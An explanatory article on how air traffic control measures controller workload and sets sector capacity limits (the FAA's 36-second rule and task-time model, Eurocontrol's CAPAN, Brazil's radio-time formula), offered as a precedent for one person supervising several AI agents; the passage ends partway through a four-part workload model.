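# Air traffic controller workload limits and sector capacity as a precedent for supervising AI agents

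## How does one controller handle many aircraft at once?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for air traffic control and runs most of it. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an older edition of the order that controllers work under, lists preventing collisions as the system's first purpose and a safe, orderly and expeditious flow of traffic as the next. Controllers on the ground use a radar display, a radio and a large body of rules to handle many aircraft at a time. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, counted the traffic in 455 blocks of airspace in and around the northeastern United States, each under its own controller or small team. In their busiest five minutes on clear days, most of these blocks held between 6 and 14 aircraft, and the average was 9.

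People who work with AI agents have begun to face a similar arrangement. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task of many steps with limited human input. An agent fleet is several agents working at the same time under one person's direction. For example, one agent might be fixing a software bug while another searches the records for earlier cases, and the person checks on each in turn. Like an aircraft, an agent can carry on alone for a while, needs a decision now and then, and can get in the way of the others. In both cases, the person's attention does not grow with the number they supervise. Aviation has explicit methods for deciding how many aircraft are too many for one person. The question is which of those methods could work for people who direct agents, and where the comparison fails.

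### One flight from runway to runway

Suppose an airliner is about to leave a large airport on an instrument flight plan, so controllers will keep it apart from other instrument traffic for the whole trip. Before it moves, the crew needs a clearance, an authorisation to proceed under stated conditions. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) gives the purpose of a clearance as preventing collisions between *known* aircraft. A controller cannot plan around traffic that nobody has reported or detected. The clearance usually matches the route and altitude that the pilot filed, but the FAA tells pilots that traffic frequently obliges controllers to specify something else.

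The tower handles the airport itself. Its staff divide the work into control jobs called positions, and one person can hold more than one. The local controller, for instance, is responsible for the runway and gives the clearance for takeoff. The crew then repeats the clearance over the radio, which is called a readback. The FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, part of its manual for pilots, requires the controller to check that the altitudes, headings and other items in a readback are right, and to correct anything wrong, distorted or missing. A clearance therefore takes a transmission each way and enough attention to compare the two.

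Soon after takeoff the flight passes to departure control, part of a terminal facility that handles aircraft climbing away from airports and descending towards them. The controller there uses radar to maintain separation, the minimum distance required between two aircraft. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* generally sets it at 3 nautical miles in terminal airspace within 40 miles of the radar antenna, and at 5 miles beyond that. The section is part of the order on controllers' procedures and phrasing, which the FAA (2026) amended in January 2026. Aircraft can also be separated by altitude, even when they are over the same spot; Welch and colleagues take 1,000 feet as the vertical minimum. A small aircraft flying behind and just below the heaviest class of airliner may need 8 miles to avoid the turbulent air in its wake. The controller keeps aircraft apart by assigning altitudes, speeds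 and headings (called vectors).

As the airliner climbs, it enters the airspace of an en route centre, which handles traffic between airports. The centre's airspace is divided into sectors, which are blocks with defined sides, a floor and a ceiling. One controller or small team handles each sector on its own radio frequency. According to the FAA, planners draw sectors around the main traffic flows, the layers of altitude and the controller's workload, so a sector's boundary already takes into account how much traffic one team can handle. The minimum distance between aircraft now rises from 3 miles to 5 at nearly all altitudes that airliners use. If the two facilities have agreed in writing, two departures may cross into the centre's airspace 3 miles apart, provided that the gap keeps growing and the first centre controller has the full 5 miles before they leave that controller's sector. Their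 courses must also diverge, or the aircraft in front must be faster and remain so.

Responsibility for the flight passes from one controller to the next by a handoff. The FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* lays down the order of events:

1. The departure controller offers the flight to the centre controller, by voice line or by computer, early enough to complete the handoff before the aircraft reaches the boundary.
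2. The centre controller checks that the aircraft on the display is the one on offer, imposes any restrictions that it needs to enter safely, and accepts.
3. The departure controller settles any conflicts remaining in the airspace that the flight is leaving, and passes on whatever the label on the radar display does not show, such as an assigned heading or a speed limit.
4. The crew changes to the centre's frequency and checks in.

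Once the offer goes out, the departure controller may not change the flight's path, altitude or speed without the receiving controller's spoken approval. Before an aircraft enters a sector, a controller there has agreed to take it, possibly with conditions, while another controller was still responsible for it.

Much of the cruise is quiet. The controller scans the display, checks that the flight is following its clearance, and looks for conflicts, which are predicted losses of separation between two aircraft if nobody acts. Software alerts the controller when two tracks are too close or soon will be. These alerts call for immediate action, but a controller who plans well has usually dealt with the problem earlier. Suppose a second airliner is climbing through our flight's altitude on a crossing course. The controller can stop the climb for a few minutes or turn one of the two aircraft. If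 the controller turns one, they also have to check that the new heading does not lead towards a third aircraft, and later return the flight to its route.

After the handoff, the next sector's controller repeats the cycle of accepting the flight, making radio contact, issuing clearances, checking readbacks, watching for conflicts and handing the flight on. Near the destination, the centre hands the airliner to approach control, which lines up arrivals for the runway, and the tower clears it to land. Each controller runs the same cycle at the same time for every other aircraft in the sector, all at different stages.

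### Pilots fly, controllers keep aircraft apart

A controller can leave an aircraft alone for minutes at a time because a crew is flying it. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the safe operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules and the clearance, and tell the controller as soon as possible. The crew also carries out instructions within narrow tolerances. For example, the FAA expects a crew with an assigned speed to hold it within 10 knots, or 0.02 of the speed of sound. Glancing at an aircraft every few minutes would be a poor way to supervise it if the controller couldn't predict roughly where it would be at the next glance.

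A controller's duties have a fixed order of priority. Separation and safety alerts come first, other required services second, and additional services third, "to the extent possible". The additional services include information about birds and help avoiding bad weather. A controller has complete discretion to stop providing them, and under the FAA's definition need not give the pilot a reason, nor may the pilot dispute it. A controller with too much to do therefore doesn't have to decide on the spot which duties to drop.

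Pilots' and controllers' jobs overlap on purpose. A pilot who believes an assigned heading is wrong has to question it, and a controller who notices an aircraft dangerously close to the ground has to warn the crew. In good visibility, pilots must look out for other traffic whether or not a controller is watching them on radar. The FAA describes this overlap as a degree of redundancy, which it expects to make up for one side's failure "in many cases". Responsibility can also shift during a flight. A pilot who has the aircraft ahead in sight may accept responsibility for keeping clear of it and its wake, which leaves the controller with one fewer pair of aircraft to keep apart.

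### Why attention usually runs out before airspace does

With this division of labour, a single aircraft takes surprisingly little of the controller's time. Welch and colleagues, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, sorted the controller's tasks by what triggers them. Background tasks, such as adjusting displays or reading weather forecasts, arise regardless of how many aircraft there are. Transition tasks occur once per flight: accepting the handoff, making first contact and taking in the flight plan. Recurring tasks, such as scanning and changes to the flight plan, repeat for as long as the aircraft is in the sector. Conflict tasks arise when two aircraft would come too close. The times that best matched the observed traffic were 15 seconds per flight for the transition, 2 seconds every five minutes for the recurring work, and 50 seconds per conflict. At those rates, an aircraft that crosses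 the sector in 20 minutes without a conflict takes 23 seconds of the controller's time, or about 2 per cent of those 20 minutes.

This estimate is probably low, because the researchers wanted an upper bound on traffic and chose assumptions that minimize workload. They also inferred some of the times from traffic counts instead of timing controllers directly. Earlier simulations by Schmidt, which they cite, had given 28 to 46 seconds of routine work per flight, depending on the type of sector. Even at 46 seconds per flight, one controller could handle many aircraft if their paths never conflicted.

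The number of possible conflicts between aircraft grows faster than the traffic. Eight aircraft make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120, so doubling the number of aircraft in the same space roughly quadruples the opportunities for conflict. Welch and colleagues give the example of a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, where conflicts take up more of the controller's time than any other kind of work by the time the sector is nearly full.

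The capacity of a sector is the most traffic it can accept in a stated period, and the published figure is its declared capacity. *ATM Sector Management* (SKYbrary Aviation Safety, 2025) defines declared capacity as a number of aircraft entering per period that allows for weather, staff, equipment and anything else that may affect the controller's workload. En route, capacity is far below what the separation rules, which fix how closely aircraft may fly, would allow. With 7 miles between aircraft horizontally and 0.2 miles vertically, which is more than the legal minimum, each aircraft would need about 30 cubic nautical miles. At the busiest moment that Welch and colleagues recorded for the high-altitude sectors as a whole, there were 749 aircraft in just over two million cubic nautical miles, or about 2,700 cubic nautical miles per aircraft.

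That comparison exaggerates the gap because it averages over all the high sectors, many of which had few aircraft only because demand was low. Aircraft on crossing courses could also hardly fly packed at the minimum distance. A busy sector gives a fairer comparison. Welch and colleagues put the limit for their sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles at 13 to 16 aircraft, depending on its shape, and 16 is also a typical observed peak for a sector of that size. The 30-mile figure alone would allow more than 300, or about twenty times as many. Any real pattern of traffic would narrow the gap somewhat, but it is wide enough to support their conclusion that controller workload limits an en route sector more than separation standards do.

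Their densest sector was also the smallest, at 58 cubic nautical miles, and at its peak it held a single aircraft. Airspace can therefore be used almost as tightly as the separation rules permit, but that takes something like one sector per aircraft. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) explains that smaller sectors and more controllers also mean more coordination between them, and that each controller has less time with an aircraft in which to build up a picture of the traffic. SKYbrary Aviation Safety gives about five minutes of flying time as a rough lower limit, below which a sector is inefficient with present equipment.

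At airports, the runway can limit how quickly aircraft land, even when the controller has attention to spare. The FAA lets controllers bring arrivals as close as 2.5 miles apart on final approach, but one of its conditions is evidence that landing aircraft spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average. The National Research Council also warns that no single workload profile represents all air traffic control, because the pattern differs between towers, terminal facilities and en route centres, and from sector to sector. The figure of 6 to 14 aircraft in the northeastern sectors therefore describes one kind of airspace with one kind of equipment, not a constant of human ability. Even there, the number of aircraft is an incomplete measure of how hard the controller is working, since the mix of aircraft, the complexity of their routes and the weather all change how much work each aircraft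 requires.

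## How is controller workload measured?

Researchers separate taskload, the demands that traffic places on a controller, from workload, the effort a particular controller makes to meet them. Two controllers with the same ten aircraft on the same routes have the same taskload, but one may be working much harder. Mogford (1995), who reviewed about thirty years of research for the FAA, traced workload to the complexity of the sector and its traffic. The controller's strategies, the quality of the equipment, and individual differences such as age and experience then raise or lower that workload.

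An aircraft count can mislead even as a measure of taskload. An Italian controllers' association timed the work of tower controllers at Catania in Sicily, where airliners on instrument flight plans share the airspace with visual flights, whose pilots navigate by looking outside. IFATCA's *VFR Traffic Workload and capacity Study* (2024), a paper from the international federation of such associations, reports that a visual flight had three times the operational impact of an instrument flight. Controllers spent longer searching for visual flights by eye. They also had more to tell their colleagues about each one, because visual flights differ in speed, route and type of approach. The study covered only one airport, and controllers' associations have an interest in showing that their members are busy, but the reasons for the difference are plausible.

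### Asking the controller

Nobody can observe effort directly, so the simplest way to measure workload is to ask the controller. A British evaluation unit developed Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) for use in simulations. A light flashes at the controller's position, usually every two minutes, and the controller presses one of five keys to rate their workload. The guide *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes level 1 as having nothing to do and being rather bored, level 3 as a busy pace that the controller could keep up continuously, and level 5 as being behind on tasks and losing track of the full picture.

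The light goes out after 20 seconds without an answer, and controllers under heavy pressure ignore it. Ratings are therefore most likely to be missing when workload is highest, though an analyst can treat a missing rating as a warning. Controllers may also overrate their workload during a quiet spell that comes right after a hard one.

Answering also takes some attention, and experiments have given different results on how much. In a simulation that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reported in 1995, controlling got slightly worse when people answered by keyboard but not when they answered aloud. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (Tattersall and Foord, 1996) found that performance dropped either way. Its participants were following a moving square with a joystick, which needs a hand and an eye all the time. A controller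 can usually look away for a few seconds, so the result may exaggerate how much answering disrupts a controller's work. The guide still recommends ISA mainly for laboratories and simulators, and in live work only if someone triggers the prompts by hand and takes responsibility for avoiding distraction.

The American counterpart is the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), in which controllers rate their workload every minute by pressing one of ten buttons. Stein (1985), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, tested it on ten en route controllers in one-hour simulations at three levels of difficulty, with averages of about 5, 9 and 10.5 aircraft on the display. The ratings rose with difficulty and correlated strongly (0.86) with those of two observers, also controllers, who sat on either side. But the ten controllers, though experienced, varied considerably in how they rated similar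 levels of activity, so a 6 from one may not mean the same as a 6 from another. Stein advised supervisors to temper any automatic prediction with what they knew of the individual.

Controllers fill in other questionnaires after the work is over. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. According to *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, controllers usually fill it in once, after a simulation of 60 to 90 minutes. This doesn't interrupt their work, but it relies on memory, and a single set of answers has to cover both the worst five minutes and the dull half hour around them. The index is therefore better for comparing two displays or two sector designs than for finding the moment when a controller became overloaded.

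### Timing tasks, counting calls and reading the body

Task timing measures workload without asking controllers to rate it. An analyst times each kind of task, adds up the time needed to handle the traffic in a given period, and divides by the time available. Welch and colleagues' model works this way, and some authorities use such calculations to set sector capacity. The method can also correct for a misleading flight count. In the 1990s the FAA estimated staffing needs mainly from the number of flights crossing a block of airspace. According to the National Academies' *Study Charge and Background*, the estimates were much higher than facility managers thought reasonable. A later model linked each event, such as a handoff or a change of altitude, to the tasks it triggers, so a sector with complicated traffic reached its limit with fewer flights.

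Adding up task times assumes that the controller does one task at a time. The National Research Council notes that a controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar display, but can't easily talk while listening to another controller. Two pairs of tasks can therefore take the same total time even though one pair is manageable and the other is nearly impossible. Observers can also time only what they see, so a controller who thinks for a minute and then issues a five-second clearance may look almost idle.

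A secondary task measures a controller's spare mental capacity. Researchers add a small, lower-priority task and record how slowly or how badly the controller does it as the main work increases. ISA can also serve as a secondary task, because the equipment records how long the controller takes to answer each prompt. However, a slow answer may only mean that the controller was in the middle of a transmission. And once controllers stop doing the secondary task altogether, it can't show how far beyond their limit they are.

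Radio time is easier to collect, since recordings run continuously and nobody has to interrupt the controller. Of the single measures in Stein's simulations, the number of calls from controller to pilots followed the ATWIT ratings most closely, with a correlation of 0.81. Squaring that correlation shows that the calls accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The rest includes silent work, such as watching two aircraft converge and deciding to leave them alone. Radio time will also fall further than the work does where text messages replace some voice calls.

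Eye trackers, heart monitors and electrodes on the scalp can record signals many times a second without requiring a response from the controller. Tattersall and Foord found that ISA ratings correlated with changes in heart rate variability, the variation in the interval between beats, but not with average heart rate. Stress and tiredness also affect these signals, so a change may not be caused by traffic. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* that worn sensors cause discomfort and stress, while cameras that follow the face and eyes raise privacy concerns.

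For those reasons, and because of regulation, they thought it very unlikely that anyone would soon collect heart or brain data from controllers in real time. Researchers have used some of the equipment with working controllers. In *Results and implications of objective fatigue and performance measurements*, Marsman, Bos and colleagues gathered eye-tracking data and reaction-test results from 20 people at five European providers to find out how an operations room could monitor fatigue. Their study focused on fatigue more than workload. It is still unclear whether any provider routinely uses such signals in live control.

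### Dynamic density: scoring the traffic itself

All these methods need a controller who is already working, or at least a list of tasks with times attached. A manager who wants to know how hard a sector is about to become needs something to calculate from the traffic. Dynamic density is a score that adds features of the traffic pattern to the number of aircraft. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, built an early version from interviews with three working controllers and two former ones. In each two-minute interval, a computer takes the number of aircraft in the sector and adds the number that:

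- turned by more than 15 degrees;
- changed speed by more than 10 knots, or 0.02 of the speed of sound;
- changed altitude by more than 750 feet;
- had their nearest neighbour within 5 nautical miles, or between 5 and 10 miles, leaving out aircraft in predicted conflicts;
- had a predicted conflict with an aircraft now within 25 miles, between 25 and 40, or between 40 and 70.

With each distance band counted separately, there are eight features. Each has a weight, which is 1 in the simplest version. If eight aircraft are cruising level and far apart, nothing is added to the aircraft count and the score is 8. If three of the same eight aircraft climb, two turn, and two that are 20 miles apart are heading for a conflict, the score becomes 8 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 15.

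Laudeman and colleagues tested the formula in four high-altitude sectors at the Denver centre. Observers sat behind the controllers for a total of 24.5 hours and logged what they did, mostly radio calls and adjustments to the display. With equal weights, the formula explained an average of 22 per cent of the variation in this activity that the aircraft count had left unexplained. Like task timing, the test misses mental work, because it compares the score only with visible actions. Radar data also can't show why an aircraft changed altitude. A routine climb and a climb to avoid another aircraft add the same amount to the score, though the second probably took more thought. The researchers' general equation included a term for the controller's intent, but they left it out of the formula because they considered it virtually impossible to measure in operations.

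Later studies compared the score with controllers' own judgements. In the largest, *Dynamic Density* (another paper with that main title), Kopardekar and Magyarits showed replays of real traffic to 72 controllers and supervisors from four centres, who rated its complexity on a seven-point scale every two minutes. This produced more than 6,400 ratings for 36 sectors. *Airspace Complexity Measurement*, by Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2009), returned to the Cleveland centre, where the earlier formula had done worst. Six controllers worked simulated traffic themselves in nine 75-minute runs and gave 693 ratings. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each approach explained.

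| Study | Aircraft count alone | Dynamic density |
|---|---|---|
| Kopardekar and Magyarits: replays, four centres | 23% | 39% |
| The same replay study, Cleveland only, as Kopardekar and colleagues report it | 13% | 32% |
| Kopardekar and colleagues: live simulation, Cleveland | 46% | 69% |

Dynamic density does better than the plain count in every row. But the plain count in the live simulation (46 per cent) also did better than the full formula in the Cleveland replays (32 per cent). Kopardekar and colleagues suggest this is because the aircraft positions were more accurate in the simulation and the controllers were handling the traffic instead of watching it. If so, the way researchers collect the data can affect the results as much as the formula does.

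The 69 per cent is also an overestimate, because the researchers started with 52 candidate variables, kept the 17 that fitted best, and assessed the result on the same 693 ratings. Kopardekar and Magyarits had set aside 12 of their 72 traffic samples for a fairer test. Of the 875 ratings in those samples that they could compare with a score, about 77 per cent were within one point and 29 per cent matched exactly. (Their own figures, 62.7 and 23.1 per cent, are lower because their total includes 205 cases with missing data.) One point on a seven-point scale can still separate moderate work from hard work.

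The errors in the Cleveland simulation generally grew as the ratings rose, probably because the data contained few high ratings. A manager would need the score most when ratings are high. The weights are also hard to interpret. The number of climbing aircraft has a negative weight in the Cleveland formula, which implies that climbs make a sector easier, but European controllers say that a mix of climbing and descending traffic adds difficulty. The weight is probably negative because many of the variables rise and fall together, so the calculation can't cleanly separate their effects.

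Planners need to score traffic that has not arrived yet. Kopardekar and Magyarits fitted a second version of the score to forecasts made up to two hours ahead. It accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 17 per cent for the forecast aircraft count. But the alerts that warn American traffic managers of a busy sector rely on aircraft counts. In *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations*, Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues (2025) say that uptake of dynamic density has been slow because it needs many inputs that are not usually available in operations, and supplying them would take considerable investment. The system they built at Boeing and partner organisations predicts aircraft counts.

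### Predicting workload with machine learning

Dynamic density gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. Machine-learning models can pick up combinations of features, such as a climb that matters only when there is crossing traffic above. Pang and colleagues cite one such model, published by Gianazza in 2017, that had an F1 score above 0.9. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. But Gianazza's models learned from records of past sector operations, so the score measures how well the model matched those records, not how well it matched what controllers felt.

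Pang and colleagues had retired approach controllers rate their workload from 1 to 7 as they worked three simulated 25-minute scenarios of arrivals at Phoenix. One scenario was ordinary, one was busy, and one was busy and included surprises such as a runway change. Their model represents the traffic at each moment as a graph, with aircraft as points and the relations between them as links, and predicts the next rating from a series of recent graphs. It was more accurate than models using hand-chosen complexity features. Predictions were better with information on how close aircraft came to each other than with traffic density alone.

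The researchers then added conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of likely ratings, such as "4 or 5", instead of a single one. The sets contained the true rating more often than single predictions matched it, but part of that gain comes from naming more than one rating. The sets also need to be small to be useful, since a supervisor can hardly act on "anything from 2 to 6". The model is meant to work elsewhere, but its data came from only a few retired controllers handling one airport's approaches.

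Work from 2025 has moved towards predicting what controllers will do. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a model that predicts from a snapshot of traffic how many clearances the controller will issue. Removing an aircraft from the snapshot and measuring how far the prediction falls gives that aircraft's share of the expected demand. A supervisor could use these shares to decide which flight to reroute, which a single score for the whole sector wouldn't show. *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction* (2025) also connects workload to the commands that controllers issue. Commands are easier to collect than ratings, since controllers produce them in their ordinary work. But a count of clearances measures taskload, and a routine clearance counts the same as one that followed several minutes of worry. The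 graph neural network paper acknowledges that the count alone is a noisy guide to the burden on the controller.

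## How is the maximum number of aircraft in a sector set?

The draft *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says there is no universal rule for calculating a sector's capacity and leaves the choice of method to each country. In most methods, planners estimate how much of a controller's time each aircraft takes, decide how much of the controller's time traffic may fill, and calculate how many aircraft fit within that limit. Results differ mainly because the methods count different kinds of work and leave different amounts of time free.

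The maximum can be an entry count, which limits how many aircraft may enter the sector in a period (usually an hour), or an occupancy count, which limits how many may be inside at the same time. The average time that aircraft spend in the sector connects the two. If 100 aircraft enter every hour and each stays for 10 minutes, about 17 are inside at any moment (100 × 10/60). A limit of 100 an hour is then roughly equivalent to a limit of 17 at once, unless the traffic arrives in bunches.

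### The 36-second rule

In 1995 the FAA introduced a simple formula for the Monitor Alert Parameter, or MAP. This is the number of aircraft at which the FAA's flow management software warns staff that a sector may become too busy. The formula divides the average time that flights spend in the sector by 36 seconds:

MAP = average flight time in the sector (in seconds) ÷ 36, up to a maximum of 18

For a sector that takes 10 minutes to cross, this gives 600 ÷ 36 = 16.7, which rounds to 17. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) has a table of the results, from 5 aircraft for a 3-minute sector to 18 for a sector that takes 11 minutes or more. Each centre took its averages from one week's traffic, Monday to Friday, between 7 am and 7 pm.

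The division makes sense if each flight requires 36 seconds of the controller's work. Suppose there are always 17 aircraft in the sector and each stays for 600 seconds. In any 600 seconds, 17 flights leave and 17 others replace them, so the controller does 17 flights' worth of work. That takes 17 × 36 = 612 seconds, slightly more than the 600 available, because 600 ÷ 36 was rounded up to 17. If each flight crossed the sector in 300 seconds, having 17 aircraft there at all times would create 612 seconds of work every 300 seconds.

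The figure of 36 seconds seems to come from an assumption about traffic rather than from timing controllers. ICAO's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a set of slides on several countries' methods, derives it from the FAA's assumption that sectors work best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes and no more than 18 in any one minute. Dividing 15 minutes (900 seconds) by 25 aircraft gives 36 seconds per aircraft. The figure is still plausible, since it falls within the 28 to 46 seconds of routine work per flight that Schmidt had found in his simulations.

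Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, pointed out that the formula is in effect a workload model that counts only the tasks that come once per flight, such as the handoff. It lets these tasks fill 100 per cent of the controller's time, but controllers also have to scan the display and resolve conflicts. The rule can still give sensible results if 36 seconds is long enough to cover this extra work, but the amount varies between sectors. Two sectors with the same crossing time get the same MAP, even if all the aircraft in one are flying level in the same direction and the other has two streams of traffic merging.

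*Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)* (Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, 2016) compared the formula's results with the values the Miami centre was using. Flights spent an average of 15.5 minutes in Miami's Sector 3, so the formula gave its maximum of 18, but the centre had set 10. In Sector 46, the average was 6.3 minutes and the formula gave 10.6, but the centre had set 15. In Sector 19, the formula's result and the centre's value were both 18.

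The researchers did not know why Miami's staff had made these changes, but flight times varied much more in Sector 3 than in Sector 46. The middle 70 per cent of flights took from about 3 to 27 minutes in Sector 3, compared with 4 to 9 minutes in Sector 46. Flights that behave alike are probably easier to handle, which would explain why the centre set the maximum below the formula's value in Sector 3 and above it in Sector 46. The average flight time also varied from week to week. Over seven similar weeks in the autumn of 2015, the choice of week changed the calculated MAP by 1.9 aircraft on average and by as many as 4.6.

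Hanson and colleagues concluded that local staff had already corrected the formula where it went wrong, and they advised the FAA to compare costs and benefits before investing in a new one. The FAA announced a replacement two years later. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explained that the old formula did not account for the workload and complexity of individual sectors, or for changes in them over time. The formula also applied only to single sectors, although centres often combine sectors under one controller or team.

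### Adding up the task times

The FAA developed the new method with the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation. According to ICAO, analysts first use observation and simulation to estimate how long each controller task takes. The tasks include accepting flights and handing them off, changing their altitudes, scanning the display, coordinating with other sectors, keeping aircraft apart, and delaying or rerouting them. The analysts then calculate the total task time in each 15-minute interval, with a new interval starting every minute of the day. They set the threshold at 810 seconds, which is 90 per cent of the interval.

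To turn this into a number of aircraft, the analysts sort the intervals by the pattern of traffic and by whether keeping aircraft apart took little work or a lot. For each pattern they take the highest traffic count observed as an alert value, presumably leaving out intervals that went over the threshold. Finally, they multiply each alert value by the share of the time that the pattern occurs and add up the products. This is ICAO's example of one sector, with the products recalculated:

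| Pattern of traffic | Work to keep aircraft apart | Alert value | Share of time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs and descents | Low | 19 | 41.0% | 7.79 |
| Cruise | Low | 22 | 32.4% | 7.13 |
| Delays with climbs and descents | Low | 21 | 12.8% | 2.69 |
| Delays | Low | 18 | 5.6% | 1.01 |
| Climbs and descents | High | 18 | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| Delays | High | 17 | 1.4% | 0.24 |
| Cruise | High | 19 | 0.8% | 0.15 |
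| Delays with climbs and descents | High | 17 | 0.5% | 0.09 |

The products add up to 20.04, so the sector's MAP is 20. ICAO's slide has 8.13 in the second row, but 22 × 32.4 per cent is 7.13. This must be a misprint, because the total on the slide is 20, and with 8.13 it would be about 21. The same misprint appears in ICAO's 2026 guidance.

The new method accounts for the difference between a sector full of cruising aircraft and one full of climbs and descents, which the 36-second rule could not. But it still produces a single number for a sector whose traffic keeps changing. In the example, the sector spends more than half its time in traffic patterns with an alert value below 20. In the hardest of these patterns, the workload would reach the threshold at 17 aircraft, but the count alone would not trigger an alert until there were 20.

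The alert values also depend on how much traffic there happened to be. In the example, delays combined with climbs and descents have an alert value of 21, which is higher than the value for either alone. The combination seems unlikely to be easier to handle, so the sector may just have been busier when both occurred. The method allows controllers and other experts to correct such results based on experience.

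### Europe's 42 minutes in an hour

Eurocontrol's method, CAPAN (Capacity Analysis), simulates a day's traffic on a computer and records the tasks that each flight would create for the controller. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* gives the example of an Airbus A319 flying from Athens to Milan through two sectors. The flight requires first and last calls, updates to its flight information, searches for conflicts, a clearance to descend from 38,000 to 34,000 feet, and a check on its altitude. Each task has a standard time, and the software adds up these times for each controller in the sector, usually for a period of one hour.

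A sector reaches its capacity when the recorded tasks take up 70 per cent of a controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour. The other 30 per cent is for recovery and for work that no specific event triggers, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. A load of 54 to 69 per cent counts as heavy. Eurocontrol settled on the 70 per cent threshold during the first CAPAN studies, while tuning the simulated tasks and comparing the results with simulations in which real controllers handled the traffic.

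At least two active controllers from each unit take part in a study and check that the simulated aircraft fly realistic routes and that the tasks match the way their unit works. According to ICAO, the analysts normally run the simulation 25 times with different entry times and aircraft performance, so that one unusually easy or difficult arrangement of traffic does not decide the result. They then fit a curve of workload against the number of aircraft entering per hour and find the number at which workload reaches 70 per cent.

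This last step can overestimate capacity if the simulated day was quiet. In light traffic, workload rises almost in proportion to the number of aircraft. A curve fitted only to light traffic will continue at that gentle slope, because it includes no measurements from when the sector is difficult. Analysts can avoid this by adding copies of existing flights until the sector is busy enough.

### Brazil's formula

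Brazil calculates capacity from the time that controllers spend on the radio. ICAO gives the formula as:

N = φT / (ητ)

N is the number of aircraft that one controller can handle at once. T is the average time an aircraft spends in the sector, η (eta) is the number of radio communications with each aircraft, and τ (tau) is their average length. φ (phi) is the "availability factor", a share of the controller's time that usually ranges from 40 per cent in airspace without radar or other surveillance to 60 per cent in airspace with it.

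In ICAO's example, φ is 60 per cent, aircraft take 12 minutes (720 seconds) to cross the sector, and each needs 6 communications of 9 seconds:

N = (0.60 × 720) / (6 × 9) = 432 / 54 = 8

Each aircraft takes 54 seconds of radio time during its 720 seconds in the sector, which is 7.5 per cent of the controller's time. Eight aircraft therefore take the full 60 per cent. If φ were 40 per cent, the maximum would be five.

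ICAO defines φ as the share of the controller's time available for planning how to separate aircraft. The formula does not quite match this definition because it counts only radio calls against that share, in effect using radio time as a proxy for the rest of the work. Brazil then adjusts the result for the main traffic flows, the complexity of the sector and the capacity of neighbouring sectors.

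The inputs have to come from local measurements. Saudi Arabia, which uses the same formula, recommends at least 25 observations of each quantity during peak traffic, spread over as many controllers as possible. Otherwise, a few controllers who talk unusually quickly or slowly could change the sector's capacity.

The Brazilian and American formulas have the same structure. For a sector that takes 12 minutes to cross, the 36-second rule would allow 20 aircraft (720 ÷ 36) if it were not capped at 18. Using 54 seconds per aircraft reduces this to 13, and filling only 60 per cent of the controller's time then reduces it to 8.

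### Why the percentages are not comparable

The FAA's 90 per cent and Eurocontrol's 70 per cent are based on different lists of tasks, so they do not show that American controllers have to work closer to their limit.

| Method | Work counted | Share of time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 36-second rule | A flat 36 seconds per flight | 100% |
| FAA task-time model | Handoffs, altitude changes, coordination, separation, delays and scanning | 90% |
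| CAPAN | Tasks triggered by events, without general monitoring | 70% |
| Brazil | Radio communications | 60% with surveillance |

Suppose a controller spends 40 minutes of an hour on tasks triggered by events and another 12 minutes scanning the display. An analyst using the FAA's list would count all 52 minutes, or 87 per cent of the hour, while one using CAPAN would count only the 40 minutes, or 67 per cent. The controller would be just below each method's limit.

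Analysts also add up the work over different periods. The FAA's model uses 15 minutes and CAPAN normally uses an hour, so a controller who works constantly for 15 minutes and then has a quiet spell could exceed the FAA's limit and stay well within CAPAN's.

American documents contain yet another 90 per cent figure. MITRE also built the staffing model that links each event in a flight to the controller's tasks. According to the National Academies, the model includes nine tasks of the lead radar controller, one of which is monitoring, and MITRE thought these made up about 90 per cent of that controller's tasks. The figure describes how much of the job the model covers, not how busy the controller is.

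### A model with four kinds of work

All these methods treat the work per aircraft as more or less fixed, or leave it to a simulation to find out how it changes. The 2007 model by Welch and colleagues gives an equation for the change. Its starting point is that the share of time a task takes is the length of the task multiplied by how often it occurs. A 15-second task that occurs twice a minute fills half the controller's time. For a sector with N aircraft, the model applies this to the four kinds of task described earlier:

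- **Background work** takes a fixed share, G_b, which the researchers assumed to be 0.1.
- **Transit work** (the transition tasks) takes τ_t seconds per flight. If each aircraft stays for T seconds, N/T flights enter per second, so the share is τ_t N/T.
- **Recurring work** takes τ_r seconds per aircraft every P seconds, so its share is τ_r N/P.
- **Conflict work** takes τ_c seconds per conflict, so its share depends on how many conflicts there are.

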